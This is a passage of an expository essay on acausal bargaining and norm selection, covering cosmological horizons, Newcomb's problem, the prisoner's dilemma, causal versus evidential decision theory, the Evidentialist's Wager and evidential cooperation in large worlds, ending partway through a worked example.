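# Acausal bargaining and norm selection among agents who cannot observe one another

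## Agents who can never observe one another: the basic tools

Acausal bargaining is the idea that agents who can never observe or affect one another might still reach something like an agreement, each doing part of what the others want because it expects them to do the same. "Acausal" means that no physical influence passes between the agents. A related problem, norm selection, is how such agents could come to follow the same general rules when nobody can propose the rules or vote on them. Both belong to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

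The central argument is that people who reason alike should cooperate even when they cannot talk, because each can expect the rest to reach the same conclusion. Hofstadter made this argument in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of magazine columns. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), applied it to civilisations scattered across a universe too large for them ever to meet. Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of reasoning is sound, and much of the disagreement goes back to a few puzzles, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

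### Out of reach for good

Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only what lies inside its light cone, the region of space and time that light from the event can reach. Two agents are causally disconnected when neither can signal or otherwise physically affect the other. No two people on Earth are causally disconnected, but in an expanding universe most pairs of places may be.

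Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, distinguishes two limits. The particle horizon bounds what we can see today. The oldest light reaching us came from places that are now about 46 billion light years away. The event horizon bounds what we will ever see of things happening now. Space expands so fast that light leaving a galaxy beyond it today will never reach us. Galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 (expansion has stretched their light to 2.8 times its original wavelength) are now crossing the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of the distant sky, crossed it long ago. We still see light that left them in the past, but nothing anyone does today in either place will ever reach the other.

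This horizon is permanent only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that it still is. But there are signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is weakening. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model of weakening dark energy. Within that model, and given the chosen data and starting assumptions, there was a 93.8 per cent probability that dark energy is of the kind that eventually makes the universe collapse. Even if the universe did collapse, a big enough space would still contain many regions that could never observe one another, since light would have only a finite time to travel before the end.

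If space curves back on itself like the surface of a ball, its radius of curvature is more than 343 billion light years, at 95 per cent confidence, according to *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025). The simplest closed space of that size has roughly two thousand times the volume of the region we can observe. But space may well not curve back at all. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a large survey of the sky with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and puts the curvature close to zero, with a slight lean towards an "open" space. The simplest flat and open spaces are infinite. Measurements of curvature will not prove that ours is, because an infinite space and a very large finite one would look the same. Most cosmologists think the universe began with inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion, which should have left any curvature far too small for present instruments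 to detect, as *SPT-3G D1* (2025) explains.

Oesterheld lists other ways the population could be large. In eternal inflation, the early burst of expansion never ends everywhere at once, and it keeps producing separate universes, some with different particles and physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In some tentative polls, between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists accept this interpretation. A universe that expands and collapses in endless cycles would also work, even if it were small, because civilisations in different cycles could not interact.

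All this supports only a conditional claim, not the existence of any particular neighbour. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, then any kind of agent with some chance of arising in a given region arises infinitely many times, including near-duplicates of us. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives the large universe only even odds should still plan mainly for it, because a choice that correlates with many others matters far more there. This argument works for people who care about total welfare, but someone who cares about *average* welfare should perhaps plan mainly for a small universe, since one planet affects the average most when there are few others.

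### A deal that nobody can make

Suppose that a civilisation beyond our horizon values music wherever anyone plays it, and that we value wild forests wherever they grow. Our descendants could fill an unused part of the galaxy with music using few resources, and the other civilisation could protect forests just as easily. Both sides would gain if each did this for the other. But neither can communicate a promise to the other, check what the other did, or reward it for cooperating or punish it for cheating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes such agents as being in a collective prisoner's dilemma.

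The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation in which each party does better by being selfish and both end up worse off for it. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discovered it in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker gave it its name, as Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other chooses. With Hofstadter's payoffs in dollars, yours first:

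| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more either way, and both players can see this, so they both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

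Causal decision theory (CDT) generalizes this reasoning into the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let *q* be your probability that the other player cooperates. Since your act cannot influence theirs, you use the same *q* whichever act you are considering. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, which is positive for every possible *q*. In ordinary life people avoid mutual defection by meeting again, guarding their reputations or signing contracts, all of which require contact.

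Now suppose the other player is an atom-for-atom copy of you, sitting in an identical room. If decisions follow from physical states, the copy will do whatever you do. This rules out two cells of the table, leaving only the outcomes where you each get 3 or each get 1.

A follower of CDT still defects, because your act has no effect on the copy in the other room and the sum above is unchanged. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it tells you about others' acts. If you cooperate, you learn that your copy does too, which is worth 3, whereas if you defect, you learn that it also defects, which is worth 1, so an EDT agent cooperates.

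A follower of functional decision theory also cooperates, but for a different reason. Under this theory, you choose the best output for your decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. Here it runs in both rooms, so your choice in effect settles both moves. Updateless decision theory is closely related and also leads to cooperation here. Under it, you choose the best overall policy, judged from before you learned the particulars of your situation.

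### Newcomb's problem

The conflict between these rules is easiest to see in a puzzle that Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Neal (2026) states it carefully in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change what the boxes contain, and you have good reason to think the predictor is reliable.

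With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, an EDT agent values the single box at $900,000 (a 90 per cent chance of the million) and both boxes at $101,000 (a 10 per cent chance of the million, plus the sure thousand). The agent prefers the single box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. A CDT agent reasons that the million is already either there or not, and that taking both boxes yields an extra thousand in either case. For a functional decision theorist, the answer depends on how the predictor works. If it ran a model of your decision procedure, the model's output matches the choice you make now, so you should take one box. If it relied on a crude statistical sign, such as your place of birth, that reason for taking one box no longer applies.

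In a 2014 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 30 per cent of philosophers chose both boxes and about 20 per cent chose one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Oesterheld, who cites the survey, finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it. Neal favours taking both boxes with any predictor that we could actually build, but argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts, so you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if you are the person and earns the person $1 million if you are the simulation, so at even odds it is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both. Even CDT then favours one box, provided that a simulated you would care how much money the real you receives.

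The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma already faces a Newcomb problem. Your partner thinks somewhat as you do, which makes them a rough simulation of you, and their move takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

CDT agents can sometimes secure cooperation by committing to it in advance. Oesterheld imagines that you learn today that someone will copy you overnight and make you play against your copies tomorrow. A CDT agent would commit now to cooperating, because the commitment would cause all the copies to cooperate. But distant civilisations will not be copied from a future version of us, so no commitment we make can causally affect them, and CDT gives us no reason to make one.

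### Hofstadter's argument

In 1983 Hofstadter put the dilemma to twenty friends by letter. Each was to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without conferring, and that one choice would apply in a game with each of the other nineteen, at the payoffs above. Each would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter hoped the players would reason by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. A valid argument leads everyone who follows it to the same conclusion, so if reason alone determines what to do in the letter game, the right choice is the same for all twenty players. A player who sees this can ignore outcomes in which some cooperate and others defect, and need only compare universal cooperation, which earns each player $57, with universal defection, which earns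 each $19. Choosing at random does not improve on cooperating, because if two players each cooperate with probability *x*, each can expect 1 + 3*x* − *x*² dollars, which is highest when *x* is 1.

Hofstadter called players who reason like this superrational. His definition is recursive, since the players must be rational, rely on one another's rationality, rely on one another's reliance, and so on. He answered the charge of believing in magic with the example of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. If you find a mistake in your working and change your answer from 49 to 39, you will also revise your guess about the answers in the envelopes, even though those answers have not changed.

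A causal decision theorist can accept most of this, including that reason gives every player the same answer, and could still hold that the answer is D. The disagreement is over whether a player may treat "we will all choose alike" as a reason to pick the better of the two uniform outcomes, or only as a fact about what will happen once each player has separately worked out what is best. Oesterheld prefers to base the case for cooperating on the similarity between the players' decision procedures, which doesn't require assuming that a single rational answer exists.

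The friends' choices did not support the theory. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while six cooperated and received $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, gave the reasoning of CDT when he said that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports, one had flipped a coin and another did not want a magazine to print his name as a defector. Twenty acquaintances are a small sample, and Hofstadter later regretted omitting a paragraph from the letter stressing that everyone would be using reason alone. Still, the record contains little evidence that anyone cooperated on superrational grounds.

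Assuming that others reason as you do can lead to doubt as well as agreement. In a variant by Bob Wolf, another of the friends, twenty people each get $1,000 if none of them presses a button. Anyone who presses gets a sure $100, and if anyone presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if you think each of the other nineteen is at least about 89 per cent likely to hold back (treating them as independent). If you waver and think you are typical, you have to suppose that all the others are wavering too.

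### How alike is alike enough

No distant agent is an exact copy in an identical room. Suppose instead that the other player matches your choice with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, you get 3 when the other player matches you and nothing otherwise, so cooperating is worth 3*p*. If you defect, you get 1 when the other player matches you and 5 when they don't:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

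An EDT agent cooperates when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. For comparison, two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice about 56 per cent of the time.

The single number *p* doesn't show how far your own choice shifts your estimate of the other player's, which is what matters. If you think the other player cooperates with probability *a* when you do and *b* when you don't, cooperating wins only when 3*a* exceeds 1 + 4*b*. Once *b* reaches one half, no value of *a* is high enough, because a player who expects that much cooperation even after defecting does at least as well by exploiting it.

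The bar also depends heavily on the stakes. Neal describes two embezzlers, each of whom can either let a $1 million payment to the other go through or cancel it and take $1,000. An EDT agent in that position cooperates as soon as the average reliability of one's choice as a guide to the other's passes 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Where help is worth a thousand times what it costs, a faint correlation will do. (Neal still thinks that the rational embezzler defects.)

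Information about the other players can eliminate the correlation between their choices and yours. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of being right who reads your card on its way to the game's organiser and tells you that eighteen of your nineteen fellow players will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so an EDT agent switches to defection. Everyone else who hears the same thing does too, and they all end up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing.

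Updateless decision theory is meant for cases like this, and a coin toss shows how it differs from EDT. If the coin lands tails, a reliable predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100, so an EDT agent refuses. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

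Agents beyond one another's horizons have no postal worker to tell them what the other has done. The isolation that rules out contracts therefore also preserves whatever evidence each agent's choice carries about the other's. They can still theorise about each other, though, and a good enough theory would have much the same effect as the postal worker's tip.

### Matching without talking

Even agents who are sure that they reason alike may not know what to do. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion-dollar prize, which is paid only if exactly one of them claims it. If they all act alike, they get nothing. Their best strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim the prize only if it lands on one particular number, which produces a single claimant a little more than a third of the time.

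More often there are several equally good ways to match. Two friends agree to meet at a railway station but forget to say where, and their phones are dead. Any spot would do if both chose it. They both go to the big clock in the main hall because it stands out and they expect each other to notice that. The clock is a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option people choose in order to match one another because it stands out. Civilisations with no shared history lack landmarks like this, but they may have mathematics in common. Treutlein suggests that a way of dividing gains that follows from a few plausible axioms could serve as their focal point.

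Disconnected agents might come to act in concert in three ways, which writers on this subject often confuse. One is cooperation through correlation, the basis of what researchers now call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In the earlier swap of music for forests, we might make some music because we regard our decision as evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are deciding to be generous too. This requires agents to decide in similar ways, but nobody has to work out what any particular stranger will do.

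Or we might make the music because we can model the music-lovers well enough to predict that they will protect forests if and only if we do our part, while they have a similar model of us. The two parties to this kind of exchange, called acausal trade, may be completely unlike each other, as long as each can predict the other. Oesterheld points out that each prediction depends on the other, so the reasoning could go on forever, which is one reason people usually discuss such trade for superintelligent AIs that might know each other's source code. He treats cooperation through correlation as the special case in which the parties can predict each other simply because they are similar.

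Finally, we might be following an acausal norm, a rule that disconnected agents follow because each can work out that the others have reason to follow it. One such norm might be to spare what others value when doing so requires little sacrifice. An agent can follow a norm without having a particular partner or exchange in mind, but it needs some reason to think that others would settle on the same rule, and focal points matter most here. An objection to one of these mechanisms may not apply to the others. If alien minds made decisions very differently from us, the argument from correlation would be much weaker, while a sufficiently good predictor could still trade with them.

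## The view that unreachable agents give no reason to act

Causal decision theorists reject the proposed swap of music for forests because nothing we do here affects whether the music-lovers beyond our horizon protect forests. If we plant forest in our spare part of the galaxy, both places will have forests if the music-lovers protect theirs, and one place will if they don't. If we make music there instead, we get one and none. Planting forest is better by our own values in either case, so we should make no music.

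This is a dominance argument, an argument that one option beats another whatever the facts turn out to be. It requires no estimate of how many distant agents exist, what they want or how generous they are. It also doesn't assume that we are selfish. If we care whether the music-lovers get what they want, we may make some music for that reason alone. The argument only rules out making music *so that* they will protect forests.

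### The same argument in game theory

Treutlein gives a formal version. Agents belong to types, where a type is a set of values together with a set of circumstances. Each agent knows its own type and has probabilities for everyone else's. The key assumption is that utilities are additively separable, which means that the total value an agent gets is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's act. For one agent among *n*, the expected value of an act *a* is then

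*s*(*a*) + (*n* − 1) × *c*

Here *s*(*a*) is the value the agent produces by its own standards, and *c* is the value, by those same standards, that it expects an average other agent to produce. If the others' acts are independent of *a*, the second term is the same for every act. However large that term is, it does not affect the comparison, so the agent should choose the act with the highest *s*.

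A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent, given its beliefs about the others' types, can expect to gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Treutlein proves that with separable utilities there is only one such equilibrium, ties aside, and in it every agent serves its own values in its own universe and ignores everyone else.

A small example shows how this can leave everyone worse off. There are two equally common types of agent and two possible acts. The selfish act is worth 3 to the agent's own type and nothing to the other type, while the sharing act is worth 2 to each type. With one other agent, each agent expects 4.5 if both are selfish (3 from their own act, plus an even chance of 3 from the other agent's) and 4 if both share. With ten others, each expects 18 if all are selfish and 22 if all share. But if everyone else shares, an agent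 who switches to the selfish act expects 23, so in equilibrium they all switch and expect only 18.

Separability holds for total utilitarians, who add up welfare wherever it occurs. It fails for average utilitarians, because the effect of one more happy life on the average depends on how well everyone else is doing. A causal decision theorist who cared about the average would therefore have to take distant agents into account, but only as circumstances beyond their influence.

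The theorem doesn't show that the causal view is right, because this kind of equilibrium assumes that an agent's act is no evidence about the others' acts. Treutlein says that such an equilibrium cannot capture the reasoning behind evidential cooperation. In a "correlated equilibrium", the players' acts may be correlated, but a player who considers deviating still treats the others' acts as fixed, which is the assumption the two sides disagree about.

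### Evidence without influence

An evidential decision theorist says that our making music would be good news about the forests, even though it wouldn't cause anyone to protect them. Causal theorists answer that good news is no reason to act unless the act helps bring it about. Their standard example is the smoking lesion, which Neal takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. Smoking itself is harmless, and she would enjoy it whether or not she is going to get cancer. Should she smoke?

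Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −100, and that 80 per cent of smokers get cancer but only 5 per cent of non-smokers do. If she judges each act by what it indicates about her chances of cancer, smoking scores 1 − 80, or −79, and abstaining scores −5. But abstaining doesn't protect her, because she already has the lesion or she doesn't. She would only be giving up a pleasure. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, and the causal theorist thinks we should treat distant agents the same way. If some shared habit of thought makes both us and the music-lovers generous, that habit is already present or absent in each place, just like the lesion.

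Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can feel that desire (the "tickle") before she decides, and it is already evidence that she has the lesion. Once she knows she has the desire, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so an EDT agent smokes too.

Neal suspects this is too clever to be the real reason people think Susan should smoke, and offers a version of the case where it fails. Everyone has the same desire to smoke and the same beliefs about cancer, but the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason causally and smoke, while those without it tend to reason evidentially and abstain. No tickle comes before the decision, so deciding to smoke is new evidence of cancer. Neal still thinks you should smoke.

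Ahmed finds this version absurd, because a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the two decision rules agree. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people would all use the same decision rule. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation, and Eells by pointing out that people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.

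This is the version that matters for distant agents, because any correlation between us and them would presumably come from similar ways of deliberating, and we can't observe how our deliberation ends until it has ended. Ahmed similarly argues that if the players in a prisoner's dilemma share a mechanism of deliberation, your final choice is still evidence about the other player's, even when you know your own desires and inclinations. The tickle defence may therefore rescue EDT from the ordinary smoking case, but it doesn't remove the conflict over distant agents.

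Neal also asks whether you should pay a small sum to learn if you have the lesion. An EDT agent apparently would pay, and would then smoke whatever the result, since after the test smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion. Neal calls this clearly irrational. Ahmed, discussing a similar test in Newcomb's problem, replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because the choice is evidence of something only before it, and that dismissing this difference assumes EDT is wrong. The reply is consistent, but it implies that the EDT agent should pay for information that cannot change what they do next.

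### When cooperators end up richer

The oldest complaint against causal decision theory (CDT), often called the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, is that people who follow it end up with less money. In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes, as CDT recommends, usually leave with much less than people who take only one.

Neal responds to this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, putting $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and in nobody's if most would take both. If you think you are typical, your choice is still evidence about what your box contains. But everyone's opaque box contains the same amount, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

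Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles this case, because the other player has not made a prediction about you in particular. If many people like the two embezzlers come from one population and are paired at random, those who cooperate (by letting the other's payment go through) end up $1,000 worse off on average than those who defect.

The result can reverse if there are several populations with different rates of cooperation and people play only against members of their own. Cooperators then tend to come from cooperative groups, meet other cooperators and get richer. Neal still recommends defecting, since you don't control which group you belong to. Distant civilisations look more like this second case, at least if those that reason alike also act alike, so the taunt is somewhat more convincing there. Whether it should persuade you again depends on whether you can have a reason to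 make a choice because it reveals which group you belong to, even though it doesn't put you in that group.

Another of Neal's examples makes EDT look odd. You are tolerant and conscientious, and you support the liberal candidate in an election, but most conscientious people support the conservative. You think your decision whether to vote is evidence only of whether other conscientious people will vote. An EDT agent stays at home, because voting would be evidence of high turnout among the conservative's supporters. A CDT agent probably stays at home too, but only because one vote is so unlikely to matter.

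Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once we spell out how the prediction works, including the version in which you might be the predictor's simulation. He attributes the appeal of the other answer partly to "quasi-magical thinking", a term from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which he thinks occurs when people are unsure how their choice and the prediction are connected. That may explain why some people take one box, but it is a less persuasive explanation of the views of philosophers like Ahmed, who know the causal structure and deny that it settles the matter.

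### Two plainer objections

People with no stake in decision theory often object that an exchange without contact isn't a trade. In a trade, I do something for you, and this leads you to do something for me. If nothing I do can reach you, you will act the same way whether or not I keep my side of the bargain, so I lose nothing by not keeping it.

Defenders of acausal bargaining reply that people often trade without some of the usual contact. A historian might learn that an ancient people loved having apples in certain places and would reward anyone who put them there. The historian has never met their descendants but has reason to think that they survive and keep the custom, and so leaves an apple in the right spot. Nobody negotiated, and the historian may never learn whether the reward was paid. Leaving the apple could still be a good bet if the reward is large enough given its probability.

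However, the example leaves out the hard part, because the descendants can look for the apple, so the apple still causes the reward. Agents beyond our horizon can only form an opinion about what we would do, and if they have already formed it, we get the reward whether or not we put out the apple. One could reply that their opinion varies with our actual choice and that this is connection enough, but CDT and EDT disagree about exactly that, and comparing acausal trade with everyday trade doesn't resolve the dispute.

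The second objection would apply even if EDT were right. Pascal argued that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics answered that many possible gods might each reward a different faith. In the same way, for every distant agent who would reward us for putting an apple somewhere, we can imagine another who would not want one there. We have met none of these agents, and they may make up a vanishingly small fraction of all the agents that could exist. Even a superintelligence could not model every possible agent in detail.

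A common reply is that all trade involves uncertainty, so we should discount the payoff by its probability and go ahead if enough is left. This deals with partners who are unlikely to exist, but not with partners who want opposite things. If the apple-lovers and the apple-haters seem equally likely and care equally, the expected payoff is zero before any discount. To answer the objection, we need a reason to think that one preference is more common or more strongly held, which might come from studying how minds evolve and what they tend to want. Without such a reason, the objection is decisive against a deal with any one imagined partner, though less so against a policy of helping a wide range of agents with little sacrifice.

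### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) ask what an altruist should do when unsure which decision theory is correct. They argue that even an altruist who thinks CDT is much more likely to be right should usually act as an EDT agent would, because more is at stake if EDT is right. They say the same argument works for functional decision theory.

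In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take B alone, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT, taking B alone is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 lives, and taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11, or 1.1 lives, so taking B alone is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life, whatever B contains.

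Now suppose you give EDT only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and weight each difference by the chance that its theory is correct. Taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088, and taking both scores 0.99 × 1, or 0.99. Taking both boxes therefore scores higher unless the stakes for EDT are at least 11.25 times as large.

The stakes for EDT are larger if similar agents elsewhere face similar boxes. Suppose that your taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 1 per cent of 8.8 lives, or 0.088, to the stakes for EDT. The stakes for CDT are still one life, because you have no effect on what those agents do. With 1,025 such agents, the stakes for EDT reach 99 lives, so 1 per cent credence in EDT exactly balances 99 per cent credence in CDT. With more agents than that, taking one box has the higher expected value. At 10 per cent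 credence in EDT, three such agents would be enough.

A thousand faintly correlated agents is a small requirement. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so the argument doesn't even require other universes. It does require that agents who choose as you do outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues think you can infer this by ordinary induction unless you have reason to think you are unusual. They add that an exact balance between the two groups would be a remarkable coincidence. That is true, but if you have no idea which group is larger, the two possibilities cancel in expectation, as they did with the rival trading partners.

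The Wager also doesn't show that we should make music. All the correlated agents in the example are saving lives, which the altruist wants anyway. A deal with the music-lovers would require our choice to be evidence about agents who value something else. In Treutlein's model, there is nothing to trade if we are certain that everyone else shares our values.

### Comparing the stakes

The calculation assumes that we should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which the opaque box holds either a million doses of the cure or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Even people who lean towards CDT may feel that they should leave the gum. But a rule for hedging is itself a kind of decision theory, and we should be uncertain about that too. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory you find most probable and never hedge. Uncertainty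 between such rules leads to a third level, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they have no solution to this regress, and defend only the conditional claim that if you should hedge, you should generally act as an EDT agent would.

Hedging between EDT and CDT also requires a common scale for their stakes. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that the two theories disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved should count the same under both. A critic could object that this scale unfairly favors EDT, just as setting the stakes of total and average utilitarianism equal in a one-person world would favor total utilitarianism. In a world of a billion people, total utilitarianism would then have a billion times more at stake and would decide every conflict between the two.

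"The Evidentialist's Wager" answers with a case in which the stakes are lower for EDT than for CDT. You choose between a sure $10,000 for charity and a likely $20,000, under the usual Newcomb rules. Your evil twin faces the same choice at half the amounts, always chooses as you do, and gives the money to a cause that exactly undoes your charity's work. CDT's stakes are $10,000, while the twin cuts EDT's from $9,600 to $4,800, so the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. According to the paper, though, such cases are rare in a world with many correlated agents, so EDT would nearly always win in practice. Anyone who distrusts arguments in which a tiny probability of a huge payoff overrides everything else will distrust this one when credence in EDT is very low. The worry is weaker for someone who puts EDT at 10 or 20 per cent because philosophers are so divided.

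An infinite universe guarantees many correlated agents but makes the value of acts harder to compare. If infinitely many copies of you each save ten people, the total is infinite, and it is the same infinity if they each save one. "The Evidentialist's Wager" distinguishes the two cases with a principle called Expected Catching Up, which considers a region around you that grows without limit. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, it always has the higher expected value within the region. The stakes under EDT then grow with the region while those under CDT stay fixed, so any credence in EDT above zero eventually favours taking one box, and the exchange rate between the theories no longer matters.

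This principle conflicts with Pareto, another principle that is hard to give up, which says that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good. Suppose we rearrange where people live, so that those saved by agents who choose the opposite of you are closer to you than those saved by agents who choose as you do. Expected Catching Up now favours taking both boxes, although nobody's welfare has changed. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that keeping Pareto, along with some other plausible assumptions, means accepting that many infinite worlds cannot be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their claim about infinite worlds to people who reject such widespread incomparability. They think these people will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

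## The view that correlated decisions justify a compromise

The Evidentialist's Wager gives an altruist a reason to take account of similar agents elsewhere, but not a reason to serve strangers' different values, such as by making music because they like it. In 2017 Oesterheld offered such a reason, arguing that agents with different values should compromise because their decisions are correlated. He began with a game similar to Hofstadter's.

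Twenty people again answer C or D by letter, but this time C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen and D gives $5 to the person answering. They get $38 each if everyone answers C and $5 each if everyone answers D. The organiser also writes that these twenty were chosen because they think alike about strange problems such as this one, so a follower of EDT who believes this should answer C.

Oesterheld's claim is that many agents in a large universe are already in this position, although nobody has written to them.

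### What has to be true

The universe has to contain a great many agents besides us, and any of the kinds of large universe that physicists propose would do.

The argument requires that some other agents make decisions as we do but want different things. Near-copies of us would probably share our values, so they don't meet this requirement. Oesterheld thinks agents that do are common because a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's values. An agent can follow EDT whether it cares about forests or music. Similarly, two friends may agree about charity but disagree about Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts this premise and suspects that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values.

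Each side also has to care about what happens in places it will never reach. If the music-lovers only want music they can hear, they gain nothing from the music we play, and they can't offer us anything if we only want forests on our own planets. Many ordinary moral views meet this condition. For example, people who think suffering is bad usually think so wherever it occurs.

Finally, each side has to be able to do a lot for the other while giving up little. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. This person can achieve 1 more unit by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art has already filled their world with it, but has left people and wild animals in misery that they could easily relieve. If the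 two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other is helping too, and both gain far more than they give up.

### Doing without contact

You treat your own decision as a sample of how agents like you decide, instead of predicting what any particular stranger will do. This means you don't need to know where those agents are or which of them care about forests.

For many values, helpers have little need to exchange messages, because the best way to help someone doesn't depend on what other helpers are doing. When the total value is a sum of separate contributions from each place, as in Treutlein's theorem, another concert is worth the same to a music-lover however many concerts others are giving. Oesterheld notes some exceptions. Someone who wants at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second, so helpers who can't communicate may duplicate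 each other's work.

The agents also do not need to check up on one another. An agent who decides to enjoy the others' generosity and give nothing back should expect similar agents to decide the same. Oesterheld describes a player called Dennis who hopes to get round this with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis would do very well if everyone followed that rule, but the others have no reason to favour him. A player called Dana who reasons in the same way will make an exception for Dana. The players share the general form of the reasoning, which is to exempt oneself, and if they all do that, they all defect.

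### Where the gains come from

One source of gain is comparative advantage. A civilisation has a comparative advantage in making music if it gives up fewer forests for each concert than another civilisation would, even if it is worse at producing both. Suppose that we value forests and can protect 10 forests or put on 25 concerts, while a richer civilisation that values music can produce 100 of either, or any mix that adds up to 100. At first we only protect forests and they only put on concerts. If we switch entirely to concerts and they move 20 of their 100 units to forests, the two civilisations together have 10 more forests and 5 more concerts than before. Both gain by their own standards without sending anything across the horizon, because each values its preferred good wherever it is produced.

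Such differences might come from physical surroundings, since one region may have dense energy sources and another a lot of empty space. They might also come from neighbours, since a civilisation in a crowded region with frequent conflicts has more opportunities to make peace. Diminishing returns are probably a more general cause. The first efforts to save species or relieve suffering in a region are likely to achieve a lot, and the last ones very little. An agent that has done most of what it wants at home therefore gains more if strangers deal with the easy cases in their own regions than if it does more work at home.

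One reason for doubt is that surroundings also shape values. A species that evolved among forests might both love forests and be unusually good at growing them. If that is typical, most civilisations are already doing what they do best, and there is less to gain from exchange.

The other source of gain is goals that serve several value systems at once. Suppose one civilisation values only lives that contain athletic success and another values only lives that contain friendship. Either could create people who win at team sports alongside their closest friends. If a unit of effort spent this way produces 0.75 units of each kind of value, compared with 1 unit of a single kind, and both civilisations spend one unit this way, each gets 1.5 units of what it values instead of 1, even if neither has a comparative advantage. This can't help two civilisations that want exactly opposite things, and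 two that want the same thing don't need a compromise.

### Counting gains and losses

In a simple version of the music and forests case, every forest-loving civilisation, including ours, can protect 10 forests or put on 25 concerts, and every music-loving one can put on 10 concerts or protect 25 forests. Suppose for now that the correlated civilisations all switch to the other side's good if we do, and otherwise all stick to their own.

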